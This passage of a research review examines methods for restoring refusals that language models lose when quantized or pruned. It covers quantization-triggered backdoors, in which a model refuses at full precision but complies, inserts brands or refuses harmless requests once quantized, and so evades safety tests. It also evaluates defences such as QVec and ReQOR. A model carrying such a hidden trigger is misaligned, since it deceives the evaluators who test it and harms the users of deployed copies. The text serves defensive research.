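Updating 60% of the weights instead of all of them saved 0.9 GPU-hours and changed the ASR by 0.2 points, about one of AdvBench's 520 requests, so selecting weights mainly saves time. Chen and colleagues cite the jump in ASR from 1.6% to 42.2% as proof that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. But the 42.2% comes from a model with no updated weights, so the jump shows the value of patching. By the paper's definition, the row without selection is the one that updates 100% of the weights, and it ties for the lowest ASR.

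The 20% row gives the idea more support, since changing only a fifth of the weights recovered 68% of the loss in half an hour. But a randomly chosen fifth might have done as well, and the paper reports no comparison with one.

The 20% version took less than a quarter of the time, which masking alone doesn't seem to explain. Masking should save only a modest part of each step, because the model has to run in full on every answer however many weights are masked, and computing the SNIP scores adds work. Chen and colleagues may have skipped whole matrices or trained for fewer steps, but they mention neither.

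Selection was also supposed to protect general ability by leaving most weights alone, but in the table, MT-Bench scores rise as more weights change. All the patched versions except the 20% one also beat the full-precision model's 6.65. Gemma likewise scores higher after patching on ordinary conversations, at 6.75, than it did originally, at 6.25. A repair that copies the original model would not normally improve on it. AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, shows no such gain. Patched Llama-2 won 69.7% of its comparisons there, and the original won 71.4%.

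The training data might explain the higher MT-Bench scores. The appendix mentions two GPT-based systems that played a user and an assistant to generate training pairs. If some preferred answers came from a stronger model, Llama-2 could have learned to write better replies and perhaps better refusals. But that passage may only describe how UltraChat's conversations were generated.

It is also unclear which data the ablation used. According to the table's caption, it was UltraChat_200k, a set of about 200,000 conversations, but according to the appendix, it was a cleaned version of Alpaca with both harmful and harmless interactions. This matters because a repair that works with only ordinary prompts would be more surprising and more convenient than one that also uses harmful requests.

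The 1.2 hours of training is too short for the full UltraChat set of 200,000 conversations. Even at an A100's theoretical peak of 312 trillion operations per second, it is enough for only about 25 million tokens of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, or 125 tokens per conversation, including both answers. Elsewhere the paper describes its ordinary set as ten conversations, but training on those would take at most a few minutes and end long before the mask's first update at step 1,000. The actual number is presumably somewhere in between.

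### Does patching give up the benefits of quantization?

Wee and colleagues object that patching needs extra data and works only for weight-only, mixed-precision quantization, so it gives up the efficiency that post-training quantization is meant to provide. This criticism partly fits the untrained version of Q-resafe, which keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, but it applies less well to the trained version.

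The repair needs extra data, but only the prompts have to be collected because the two models write the answers. It also requires running the full-precision model, which takes up 12.6 GB for Llama-2-7B-Chat. That is an obstacle for someone who quantized the model because their computer couldn't hold the original, although they could rent a larger machine.

Preparing the model also takes longer, though only once. Wee and colleagues' contrastive loss adds about 4 minutes to a 22-minute quantization run on an A100, while Q-resafe adds 72 minutes to the time the initial quantization took.

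After patching, the 4-bit Llama-2 is 3.5 GB, the same size as the LLM-QAT copy and 0.7 GB larger than the AQLM and QLoRA copies. This suggests that the patched model doesn't store large numbers of 16-bit weights. But the size figures aren't fully reliable, because the paper gives the same quantized sizes for Gemma as for Llama-2. Gemma is 17.1 GB at 16 bits, so a 4-bit copy should be about 4.3 GB, but the paper lists it as 3.5 GB.

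The restriction to weight-only quantization is also too strong as stated, since Chen and colleagues patched LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well. But they report no patch for a model with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W4A4), the setting that Wee and colleagues study. Wee and colleagues did not include Q-resafe among their baselines. Their best-documented gain is on a multiple-choice test, while Chen and colleagues' gains are in written replies, so we can't tell from the published numbers which approach preserves more refusals.

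### Newer models and other quick repairs

There is little independent evidence on Q-resafe. SafeTune, the repair library that Seth and colleagues released in September 2026, includes Q-resafe, but their paper reports no results for it. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) examines social bias in three quantized models. At 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items that had shown no bias at full precision. The paper still describes brief safety training after quantization as a promising direction for future work. It suggests that a small set of ambiguous prompts could get the models to answer "unknown" again, but doesn't test the idea.

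Some repairs for fine-tuned models are much faster than Q-resafe. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's original weights from those of a copy with extra safety training, then adds a multiple of the difference to the damaged model's weights. SafeMerge makes a similar correction, but only in layers where the damaged model has drifted from the safe direction. Seth and colleagues applied both methods to a Llama-3.2-3B model whose refusal rate on the HarmBench requests had fallen from 87.0% to 57.5% after training on medical consultations. Each method raised the rate to 72.0% in less than five seconds, recovering 49% of the loss.

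The strength of such edits needs careful tuning. In a separate run, a full-strength task arithmetic patch cut the medical model's refusal rate to 13.5% and its accuracy on medical exam questions from about 50% to 20.7%. The patch that worked used only 0.2 times the difference. On a 4-bit model, rounding would erase many changes that small unless the software stored them separately. Seth and colleagues tested these repairs only at 16 bits.

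Results for quick repairs also vary widely between experiments. SafeLoRA removed nearly all the harmful compliance that Le had trained into a quantized Llama-2, but it did much worse when Tan and colleagues compared it with Q-realign. On a full-precision Llama-2 fine-tuned with 10% harmful examples, it lowered the share of harmful replies only from 44.2% to 34.0%, a recovery share of 23%. A high recovery share on one damaged model is therefore weak evidence that the same repair will work on another.

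A useful replication of Q-resafe would start from a recent chat model that had measurably lost refusals through rounding alone. It would compare SFT, plain DPO and Q-resafe on the same prompts, with several values of β and with random masks as a control. SafeTune already includes a suitable over-refusal test of 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming, scored separately from the harmful ones. If a smaller β lowered the ASR while refusals of those harmless requests rose above the original model's rate, the repair would be making the model refuse too much.

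## Can repair remove harmful behaviour planted to appear only after quantization?

Two methods from 2026, QVec and ReQOR, removed most of the harmful behaviour that researchers had planted in models with one to seven billion parameters. QVec sometimes ruined the model and failed against one type of attack. ReQOR worked against both types of attack tested and only slightly reduced the models' general ability. Neither has been tested on refusals that ordinary quantization weakened by accident.

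### When the original only looks safe

An attacker can prepare a model so that it refuses harmful requests at full precision but complies with them once quantized. Dong, Li and Guo (2025) demonstrated this in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* and found that the weakness could survive later fine-tuning.

Safety tests on the full-precision model miss this kind of planted weakness because the model still refuses at that precision. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) calls this the validation–deployment gap. Testing the quantized copy helps, but only for behaviours the tester thinks to check. Researchers have also planted other behaviours, including writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, and mentioning a particular brand.

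A defender who doesn't know what was planted can't choose suitable prompts for preference-based patching or use an attack success rate to tune a repair. Training before release doesn't help either if the publisher is the attacker.

A repair can still use the full-precision model as a reference, since the planted behaviour is inactive there. But that model may have other faults that nobody has found, and a repair that copies it will copy those too.

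The earlier defences were designed for image classifiers. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) changed whether some weights round up or down. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, from an overlapping group, instead corrected the quantized model's activations layer by layer. Unlike a classifier, which handles each image once, a language model feeds its own output back in, so errors can build up over a reply.

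### Subtracting the shift caused by quantization

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, apply task arithmetic to the shift that quantization causes in a model's weights. Their method, QVec, quantizes the model once and computes this shift:

δ = Q(W) − W

It then moves the original weights a fraction α of that distance in the opposite direction, and quantizes the result:

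W′ = W − αδ

The final model is Q(W′), which is the same size as an ordinary quantized copy and needs no extra computation when it runs.

Suppose the grid has a step of 0.1 and α is 0.3. A weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.4, so its shift is 0.03. The correction moves it to 0.361, which still rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.36 has a shift of 0.04 and moves to 0.348, which rounds to 0.3. QVec therefore changes the rounded value only of weights already close to the midpoint between two grid points.

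A simple calculation, not in the paper, suggests how large α should be. If rounding errors are spread evenly and the grid doesn't move, an α of 0.3 makes about 23% of the weights round the other way. The fraction of the original error pattern left in the new one is

3 / (1 + α)² − 2

This is 1 when α is 0 and falls to zero when α is about 0.22. At 0.3 it is −0.22, so the original pattern is slightly reversed. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that an α between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best. However, the model becomes less accurate, because the total squared rounding error rises by about a third when α is 0.3.

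The direction of the correction matters as well as its size. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the values of δ within each layer, they needed an α of about 0.8 to get the lowest ASR.

QVec chooses α by trying several values. It keeps those that preserve at least 95% or 98% of the model's accuracy, both before and after quantization, and picks the one with the lowest ASR. For language models, accuracy means the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If no value passes, QVec sets α to zero and the model gets no protection. Measuring ASR requires examples of the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal.

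### What QVec removed

Yang and colleagues tested two planted behaviours in Gemma-2B. One inserted a keyword into replies, and the other made the model refuse harmless requests. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred:

| Planted behaviour | Format | Full precision | Quantized | After QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted keyword | LLM.int8() | 0.07% | 92.9% | 0.07% |
| Inserted keyword | FP4 | 0.07% | 80.4% | 0.07% |
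| Inserted keyword | NF4 | 0.07% | 89.3% | 0.07% |
| Over-refusal | LLM.int8() | 1.6% | 25.9% | 3.4% |
| Over-refusal | FP4 | 2.4% | 60.7% | 10.3% |
| Over-refusal | NF4 | 2.7% | 39.5% | 6.9% |

QVec removed the keyword almost completely, along with 86% to 93% of the added refusals. MMLU scores fell by 1.0 to 7.0 points in the keyword tests, with the largest drop in NF4. Adding random noise to the weights before quantization was competitive with QVec. In FP4, it removed the keyword just as well and reduced over-refusal further, to 3.7%.

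QVec did clearly better than noise on StarCoder-1B, a programming model that had been prepared to write insecure code. Under LLM.int8() quantization, the share of secure code was 2.7% without a defence, 48.4% with noise and 77% with QVec. The full-precision model's share was 49%, so QVec made the model's code more secure than it was before quantization. The paper doesn't test a model that loses its refusals.

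Yang and colleagues also designed an attack to make the shift harder to correct. In an 8-bit Gemma-2B, QVec reduced the share of replies containing the keyword from 89.7% to 0.33%. It did less well on a 4-bit image classifier, where it lowered the attack success rate from 50.1% to 20.3%, although this attack had already cut the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 53%. These results are encouraging, but the defenders designed the attack themselves, and its only test on a language model covered one behaviour in one format.

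### Repairing the layers with ReQOR

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) corrects the outputs of the quantized layers without changing the quantized weights. It compares each layer with its full-precision version while the model answers harmless prompts.

Simply running the two models side by side would give a misleading comparison. By the tenth layer, the quantized model's activations already contain errors from the first nine, so a difference in output could come from any of them. ReQOR therefore gives both versions of a layer the same input x, taken from the quantized model as it runs, and records

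c(x) = Wx − Ŵx

where Ŵ is the quantized weight matrix. Any difference now comes from that layer alone.

The repair has four steps:

1. The quantized model writes up to 16 tokens in reply to each of 50 harmless prompts.
2. For every layer, ReQOR collects the differences c(x) at each token.
3. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these differences are largest, and ReQOR puts the leading ones in the columns of a matrix B.
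4. ReQOR restores the full-precision output along those directions:

repaired output = Ŵx + BBᵀ(W − Ŵ)x

For example, suppose a layer with two outputs gives (1.0, 0.5) at full precision and (0.7, 0.6) when quantized. If B contains only the direction of the first output, the repaired layer gives (1.0, 0.6).

The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and Bᵀ(W − Ŵ), so it has the same form as a low-rank adapter (LoRA). ReQOR computes it without training and stores it next to the quantized weights at higher precision. The small version keeps 32 directions per layer, and the full version keeps every direction that appeared in the calibration text.

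### Results for three kinds of planted behaviour

Seo and colleagues tested four models with two to three billion parameters or slightly fewer, using three related attacks and the formats INT8, NF4 and FP4. They fixed α at 0.3 for QVec, since a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't tune it. The averages below, calculated from their results, weight each combination of model and attack equally:

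| Version | Brand name inserted | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.2% | +2.5 |
| Quantized, no defence | 41.2% | 32.9% | 86.1% | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% | −0.7 |
| QVec | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% | −6.9 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | +1.3 |
| ReQOR, full | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.0% | +2.2 |

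On average, each of the four defences recovered about 100% of lost refusals. The success of random noise suggests that the behaviour these attacks planted was fragile. However, the amount of noise mattered. With a tenth as much, one model still answered 47.6% of harmful requests, and with ten times as much, general ability collapsed.

QVec's low rate of harmful answers is partly misleading. One attack removed the refusals of Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen2.5 models. After QVec, all six of their 4-bit copies scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%. The judge counted a reply as harmful only if it gave real help with a harmful request, so a model too damaged to help would pass. QVec's own accuracy check would have rejected this α, but QVec would then have had to use a weaker correction or none.

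ReQOR also failed in some cases that the averages don't show. In an 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B prepared to refuse harmless requests, the full version of ReQOR lowered the refusal rate only from 54.7% to 30.7%, while QVec lowered it to 3.3%. Seo and colleagues also left out one 8-bit Gemma model because it answered 66.7% of harmful requests even at full precision. A repair that relies on the full-precision model would have had little safe behaviour to copy.

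The ReQOR tests report over-refusal only for the models that were set up to over-refuse, so they don't show whether a model whose refusals ReQOR restored also refuses more harmless requests than the original.

### A different type of attack

The defences differed most clearly against an attack that works differently. Averaged over eight cases, the attack caused the planted behaviour 68.2% of the time. Noise lowered this to 58.7%, QVec to 65.6%, and ReQOR to 6.9% with 32 directions and 0.3% in full.

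The tests on lost refusals used Qwen2.5-7B, which answered no harmful requests at full precision:

| Format | No defence | QVec | ReQOR, 32 directions | ReQOR, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 71.3% | 74.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| NF4 | 66.0% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.7% |
| FP4 | 75.3% | 65.3% | 28.7% | 1.3% |

The small version recovered only 62% to 67% of the loss at 4 bits. QVec might have done better with a different α, but a defender couldn't have known which value to choose.

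ReQOR has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works, which Seo and colleagues name as an open problem. Its advantage over QVec may shrink once someone designs an attack against it.

### Does it matter which directions are restored?

Seo and colleagues included the random control that is missing from the studies of safety-critical weights. After quantization, a Gemma-2-2B model with planted harmful behaviour answered 88.9% of harmful requests. Restoring the 32 leading directions cut this to zero, but restoring 32 random directions from the same set of differences left it at 85.4%. The repair therefore depends on which directions ReQOR restores, not just how many. But the leading directions are by definition those with the largest differences, so restoring them also makes a larger correction. This test can't separate the effect of which directions are restored from the effect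 of the correction's size.

A single direction per layer was enough in the nine cases examined, which covered three models in three formats. Directions taken from the weight differences alone, without running any text through the model, left an average attack success rate of 30.0% with one direction and 0.7% with 32.

Harmless prompts on other subjects also worked, though less consistently. In a harder case, where Gemma-2-2B had lost its refusals, the model still answered between 4.7% and 10.9% of harmful requests with the small version, depending on whether the harmless prompts were conversations, general instructions, mathematics or code. The full version kept this rate below 2% for every type of prompt.

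### Requirements and costs

Both methods need the full-precision weights, so neither can repair a 4-bit copy whose original is unavailable. QVec also has to quantize the model and measure its accuracy again for every α it tries. ReQOR runs 50 short prompts and has no strength to tune, but it does require choosing the number of directions.

ReQOR makes the quantized model larger. The quantized models averaged 2.81 GiB, rising to 2.90 GiB after the small repair and 4.90 GiB after the full repair. The originals averaged 9.74 GiB at 32 bits per weight, or about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. A fully repaired model therefore takes about as much memory as an ordinary 16-bit model, so someone with room for it could skip quantization.

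On Qwen2.5-3B, calibrating the full version on 10 prompts instead of 50 shrank the correction from about 2.6 GiB to 0.6 GiB, while the average ASR rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%. That test used one of the easier attacks. Seo and colleagues don't report how much the extra matrices slow the model down.

### Would either method repair accidental loss?

Seo and colleagues ran both defences on ordinary models with no planted behaviour, but measured only general ability. The full ReQOR repair raised the average MMLU score from 59.3% to 60.7%, and QVec lowered each model's score by less than one point. These models would have been a poor test of refusals anyway, since the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B answered 1.3% of harmful requests at full precision and 2.0% in FP4, a difference of one reply in 150.

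ReQOR is more likely to restore refusals that quantization removes by accident. Its formula doesn't depend on the behaviour having been planted, and Seo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it gives the same correction as two existing methods for restoring general accuracy. With enough directions, the repaired layers approach the full-precision ones, so lost refusals should return. A repair that uses fewer directions is less certain to help. In the models with planted behaviour, the leading direction accounted for 32% to 40% of the squared difference between the quantized and full-precision layers, compared with 16% to 25% in ordinary models. Accidental damage is probably spread over more directions, and harmless prompts may not reveal the ones that matter for refusing.

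QVec could easily remove one accidental shift in behaviour and introduce another of the same size, because it would replace one pattern of rounding errors with another. Before the second quantization, W′ with α set to 1 is the same as Kaya's reversed copies. Those copies shifted in the opposite direction to the real 4-bit copies, so subtracting δ might cancel an accidental loss. But the second quantization adds new errors, and Kaya's random error patterns moved Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by as much as 7 points in either direction.

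Success against planted behaviour is also weak evidence that a repair can fix small losses of refusals. The 32-direction repair cut one Gemma-2-2B model's rate of harmful answers from 84.2% to 9.8%, but the full-precision model's rate was 1.8%. The remaining gap of 8 percentage points is larger than the entire loss in many ordinary 4-bit copies. A better test would use a copy with a large accidental loss, such as the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B that Kadadekar studied. QVec assumes rounding to the nearest grid point, which GPTQ doesn't always do, but ReQOR could be applied to that copy without modification.

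## How can refusals be kept or restored when weights are pruned?

Deleting half of a model's weights can weaken its refusals more than rounding all of them to 4 bits, and the published repairs usually recover only part of the loss. The best-documented repair puts back a tiny number of the deleted weights and recovered 15% to 37% of the lost safety in five of six models. Short fine-tuning on the original model's own replies seems to restore more, including the original's refusals of harmless requests.

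### Why deleting does more damage than rounding

Pruning changes a model's weights more than rounding does, even though pruning methods limit the damage by deleting weights that matter little. On a grid with a step of 0.1, rounding changes a weight of 0.37 by 0.03, while deleting it changes it by 0.37. If the weights follow a bell curve, deleting the smallest half removes about 7% of their total squared size, and rounding them all to 4 bits in groups of 128 causes a squared error of about 1%. Rounding to 4 bits also saves more memory. It shrinks a 16-bit model to about a quarter of its size, while deleting half the weights leaves somewhat more than half, because the software must record which weights remain.

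Elluru and colleagues compared the effects on refusals in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, the image-reading model in which they also pruned individual components. They used Wanda at four levels of sparsity and the 4-bit format NF4:

| Version | Coherent refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% sparsity | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% sparsity | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
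| 30% sparsity | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% sparsity | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

At 50% sparsity, the model's refusal rate fell by 17 points, but it answered fewer harmful requests than the original model because so many of its replies were incoherent. Quantizing to NF4 lowered the refusal rate by 5.1 points, which is between the drops at 20% and 30% sparsity.

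Wanda removes individual weights, leaving scattered zeros that give ordinary processors little speedup. Other methods remove weights in regular patterns. A 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, structured pruning removes whole channels or attention heads, and depth pruning removes entire layers.

### The refusal direction moves

Chhabra and Khalili offer an explanation for the difference between pruning and quantization. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they computed a candidate refusal direction at every layer and at several tokens near the end of the prompt, then kept the candidate whose removal suppressed refusals most. In the table, token −1 is the last one before the reply, and a cosine similarity of 1 means the direction didn't change.

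| Model and compression | Layer | Token | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 14 → 14 | −1 → −5 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2, Wanda with refusals | 14 → 12 | −1 → −5 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2, smallest weights deleted | 14 → 12 | −1 → −5 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() and AWQ | 14 → 14 | −1 → −1 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 12 → 12 | −5 → −5 | 0.90 |
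| Llama-3, Wanda with refusals | 12 → 13 | unclear | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, LLM.int8() and AWQ | 12 → 12 | −5 → −5 | 0.99 |

One token entry is unclear because the paper gives two different starting positions for Llama-3. All the pruned copies had 50% sparsity and both quantization methods used 8 bits, so the nominal savings were equal. But 8-bit rounding hardly changes any weight, so it is not surprising that the direction did not move.

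Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer because the direction is stable, but they report no attack success rates for those models. Results from Kadadekar's 4-bit copies and from Chhabra and Khalili's own copies calibrated on refusals also show that the direction poorly predicts how reliably a model refuses.

Some of the apparent movement may come from the selection step, which used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to choose between candidates. If two candidates work about equally well, a small change can switch which one is selected, and the cosine then compares directions from different layers or tokens. Comparing directions at the same layer and token would avoid this.

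Elluru and colleagues found independent evidence that pruning rotates a model's representations. They compared internal features in the vision parts of two models before and after compression. Among the features that survived, the average cosine similarity was 0.10 and 0.47 after 50% pruning, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 after 4-bit rounding. But these features described images and were not specifically related to refusal.

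### AIRD: amplifying the original direction

Chhabra and Khalili's repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), edits one layer of the pruned model:

1. Find the refusal direction r in the original model and note its layer.
2. In the same layer of the pruned model, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the running sum of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. One is the attention output and the other the feed-forward output.
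3. Replace each matrix W with

W + α r rᵀ W

AIRD uses an α of 0.02 for the attention matrix and 0.01 for the feed-forward matrix. If r has length 1, the edit multiplies the part of the layer's output that lies along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a component of 5.0 along r in the attention output would become 5.1. The paper's formula uses r at its original length, so the real boost could be larger. The edit also enlarges components that point away from refusal, so it widens existing differences between requests rather than pushing every request towards refusal.

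The paper reports relative changes in ASR. Applied to the pruned models' ASRs, they give these results for the copies that had clearly lost refusals:

| Pruned model and test | Original | Pruned | After AIRD | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda, adversarial suffix | 9% | 24% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, decoding attack without template | 27% | 32% | 28% | 86% |
| Llama-2, smallest weights deleted, plain request | 16% | 60% | 48% | 27% |
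| Llama-2, smallest weights deleted, adversarial suffix | 9% | 35% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, adversarial suffix | 1% | 13% | 11% | 18% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, decoding attack without template | 5% | 12% | 10% | 29% |

The Wanda copies in this table used ordinary instructions for calibration. The copies calibrated on refusals did at least as well without any edit. Adding AIRD to them lowered Llama-2's ASR against adversarial suffixes from 13% to 11% and left Llama-3's at 4%.

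Most of these gains amount to a few replies out of 100, and at least one reported change is impossible. On plain requests, the ASR of a Llama-3 copy supposedly fell by 18.4% from 1%, which is a single reply. As in their calibration tests, a keyword judge scored the replies and over-refusal was not tested.

The results also leave it unclear why AIRD works. After the edit, the refusal direction was still almost parallel to that of the unrepaired pruned model (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). If the displaced direction had caused the loss of refusals, one would expect a successful repair to move it back.

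AIRD's edit takes less than 10 seconds, and finding and checking a refusal direction takes about 15 minutes. Average scores on general tasks barely changed. The edit fills in the zeros in the two matrices, so about 1% of the weights deleted from Llama-2-7B become nonzero again. Storing the correction separately would avoid this and would take little space, because the correction is only two vectors, r and rᵀW, for each matrix.

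### Putting back the weights that matter

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, restore some of the deleted weights to their original values. They developed the method for vision-language models and prune only the language part.

The method first looks for important attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. It masks one head at a time by multiplying the head's query, key or value matrix by a number close to zero, then compares the model's activations on malicious instructions with and without the mask. A singular value decomposition extracts the main directions from each set of activations, and the head's score is the sum of the angles between the two sets of directions. A high score shows that the head affects how the model processes harmful requests, but not necessarily that it helps the model refuse them.

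Within the highest-scoring heads, the method ranks every weight twice, for safety on harmful examples with refusals and for utility on harmless examples with ordinary answers. The paper calls these weights "neurons". The scoring rule can be Wanda, SparseGPT or SNIP. At 50% sparsity, pruning keeps the top 50% by utility, and the repair then restores

(top q% for safety ∩ top p_max% for utility) − top 50% for utility

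With q = 35 and p_max = 70, a deleted weight is restored if it ranks in the top 35% for safety and between 50% and 70% from the top for utility. A weight in the bottom 30% for utility stays deleted, however much it matters for safety. This limit is meant to protect general ability, but it could exclude weights that matter only for refusals.

Li and colleagues pruned six models to 50% sparsity with Wanda. The ASRs below are averages over two sets of harmful requests, and a classifier judged the replies:

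| Model | Original | Pruned | Repaired | Recovery share | Restored per million deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% | 2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% | 180 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% | 7 |

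Surprisingly, restoring just two in every million deleted weights improved the two Qwen models by 3.5 and 5.5 points. The evidence for the other models is weaker. For LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3, the repair prevented seven harmful replies across the 968 requests in the two test sets.

The full recovery in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral also depended on the settings. Li and colleagues got it with q = 35 and four attention heads. When they raised q to 50, the recovery share fell to 54%, and when they also used eight heads, it fell to 36%. They tried these settings on the same measure they report, so the best result is probably too optimistic.

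For Qwen2.5-VL, the choice of pruning method mattered more than the repair. At the same sparsity, the attack success rate was 6.4% with SNIP and 3.1% with SparseGPT before any repair, compared with 11.0% with Wanda after repair. The SNIP-pruned model also scored slightly higher than the Wanda-pruned one on general tasks, so anyone pruning this model could avoid most of the loss of refusals by not using Wanda.

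The repair worked best at moderate sparsity. In Qwen2-VL, it recovered 17% of the loss at 40% sparsity, 35% at 50% and 7% at 60%. In the 2:4 pattern, it recovered 21% for both Qwen models. However, restoring a third weight in a group of four breaks the pattern that the hardware speedup depends on, so the software would have to store the restored weights separately.

Li and colleagues also tested two text-only models at 50% sparsity, using 100 AdvBench requests. Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 0% to 6% after pruning and fell to 4% after the repair. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 4% to 23%, then fell to 19%. The repair therefore reversed 33% of the increase for Qwen and 21% for Llama, but the Qwen figure represents only two replies.

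Li and colleagues also restored the selected heads in full to test whether choosing individual weights helps. In Qwen2.5-VL, this put back 650 times as many weights as the selective repair and gave an ASR of 9.4% on one test set, compared with 9.0% for the selective repair. They take this as a sign that some weights harm safety, but the difference is two replies out of 500. A better control would be to restore a random set of weights of the same size as the selective repair. The paper doesn't include this control or test for over-refusal.

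The head scores may be more useful as a warning. Across the six models, the sum of a model's head scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the safety it lost to pruning. A developer might use this sum to spot vulnerable models, or train a model to depend less on a few neurons, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) propose in *Addition by Subtraction*.

### Choosing what to prune for each request

Dynamic pruning selects which parts of the model to skip for each batch of requests. One such method, Probe Pruning, first runs a few of the tokens through several layers and uses the resulting activations to select what to skip. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) add a check for harmful prompts and call the result Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning.

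Before run time, the method records how active each channel (one input of a weight matrix) is on general text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. At run time, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probe's activity pattern with the harmless and harmful records. If the pattern is closer to the harmful record, the method protects the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. The paper prints the inequality with the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint, since its diagram and explanation both match the rule described here.

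With a pruning ratio of 0.3, for example, a layer of 1,000 channels keeps 700. For an ordinary prompt, the method keeps the 700 channels with the highest importance scores. For a prompt flagged as harmful, it first keeps the 300 channels most active on harmful prompts, then the 400 highest-scoring channels from the rest. Both cases keep 700 channels, so protecting the 300 adds no computation in the pruned layers.

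Patel and colleagues measured refusal rates on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, at a pruning ratio of 0.3. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, they report 57% with protection, 38% with plain Probe Pruning and 32% when the channels were chosen at random. For Gemma-3-12B, protection raised the rate by 13% relative to Probe Pruning and 48% relative to random choice. The gains were 37% and 61% for another model, which they again call Llama-2 but which is presumably Qwen2.5-14B, the third model in the study.

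These refusal rates can't show how much of the loss came back, because the text doesn't give the unpruned models' rates. A separate table treats the unpruned model's decisions as correct and reports how often the pruned model accepts a prompt that it should refuse:

| Model and pruning ratio | Probe Pruning | With protection | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 0.15 | 29.0% | 20.1% | 31% |
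| Llama-2-7B, 0.3 | 31.3% | 25.4% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.15 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.3 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 46% |

For Llama-2 at 0.3, the paper's text gives 35.3% and 21.6% instead, which would raise the last figure to 39%. Overall agreement with the unpruned model also improved, from 62% to 74% for Llama-2 in the table, so the method didn't simply make the model refuse everything.

With protection, Llama-2 reached a refusal rate of 50% at 10.3 billion operations per token. The unpruned model uses about 13.5 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per weight, so pruning cuts computation by roughly a quarter. Memory use doesn't fall, because the next batch may need any of the skipped weights.

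If the check misses a harmful prompt, the method falls back on ordinary Probe Pruning, which lacks the extra protection. Patel and colleagues say that conservative settings reduce this risk, but they do not report how often the check misses harmful prompts. They ran prompts in batches of 20 and combined activity across each batch, so one harmful prompt among 19 harmless ones might not trigger the check. The harmful record also came from WildJailbreak, though from different prompts, and attacks written in another style could be harder to detect.

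### Retraining after heavier pruning

Most models need retraining once enough of their weights are pruned. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that, with web text as the calibration data, Llama-3.1-8B kept about three quarters of its general ability at 50% sparsity but only about half at 60%. These results don't cover refusals, and neither AIRD nor Hierarchical Safety Realignment was tested above 50% sparsity on text-only models.

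The nearest evidence comes from depth pruning. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed 12.5% to 25% of the layers from four text-only models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66% to 97% of XSTest's unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterward. They also lost nearly all their ability to do mathematics and call software tools.

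The researchers then fine-tuned each model on one million tokens, divided equally among six kinds of data. One kind was safety data, a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The unpruned model wrote the replies, so the pruned one learned to copy its refusals. The balanced safety score, which averages the rates of refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, returned to between 96% and 104% of its original value.

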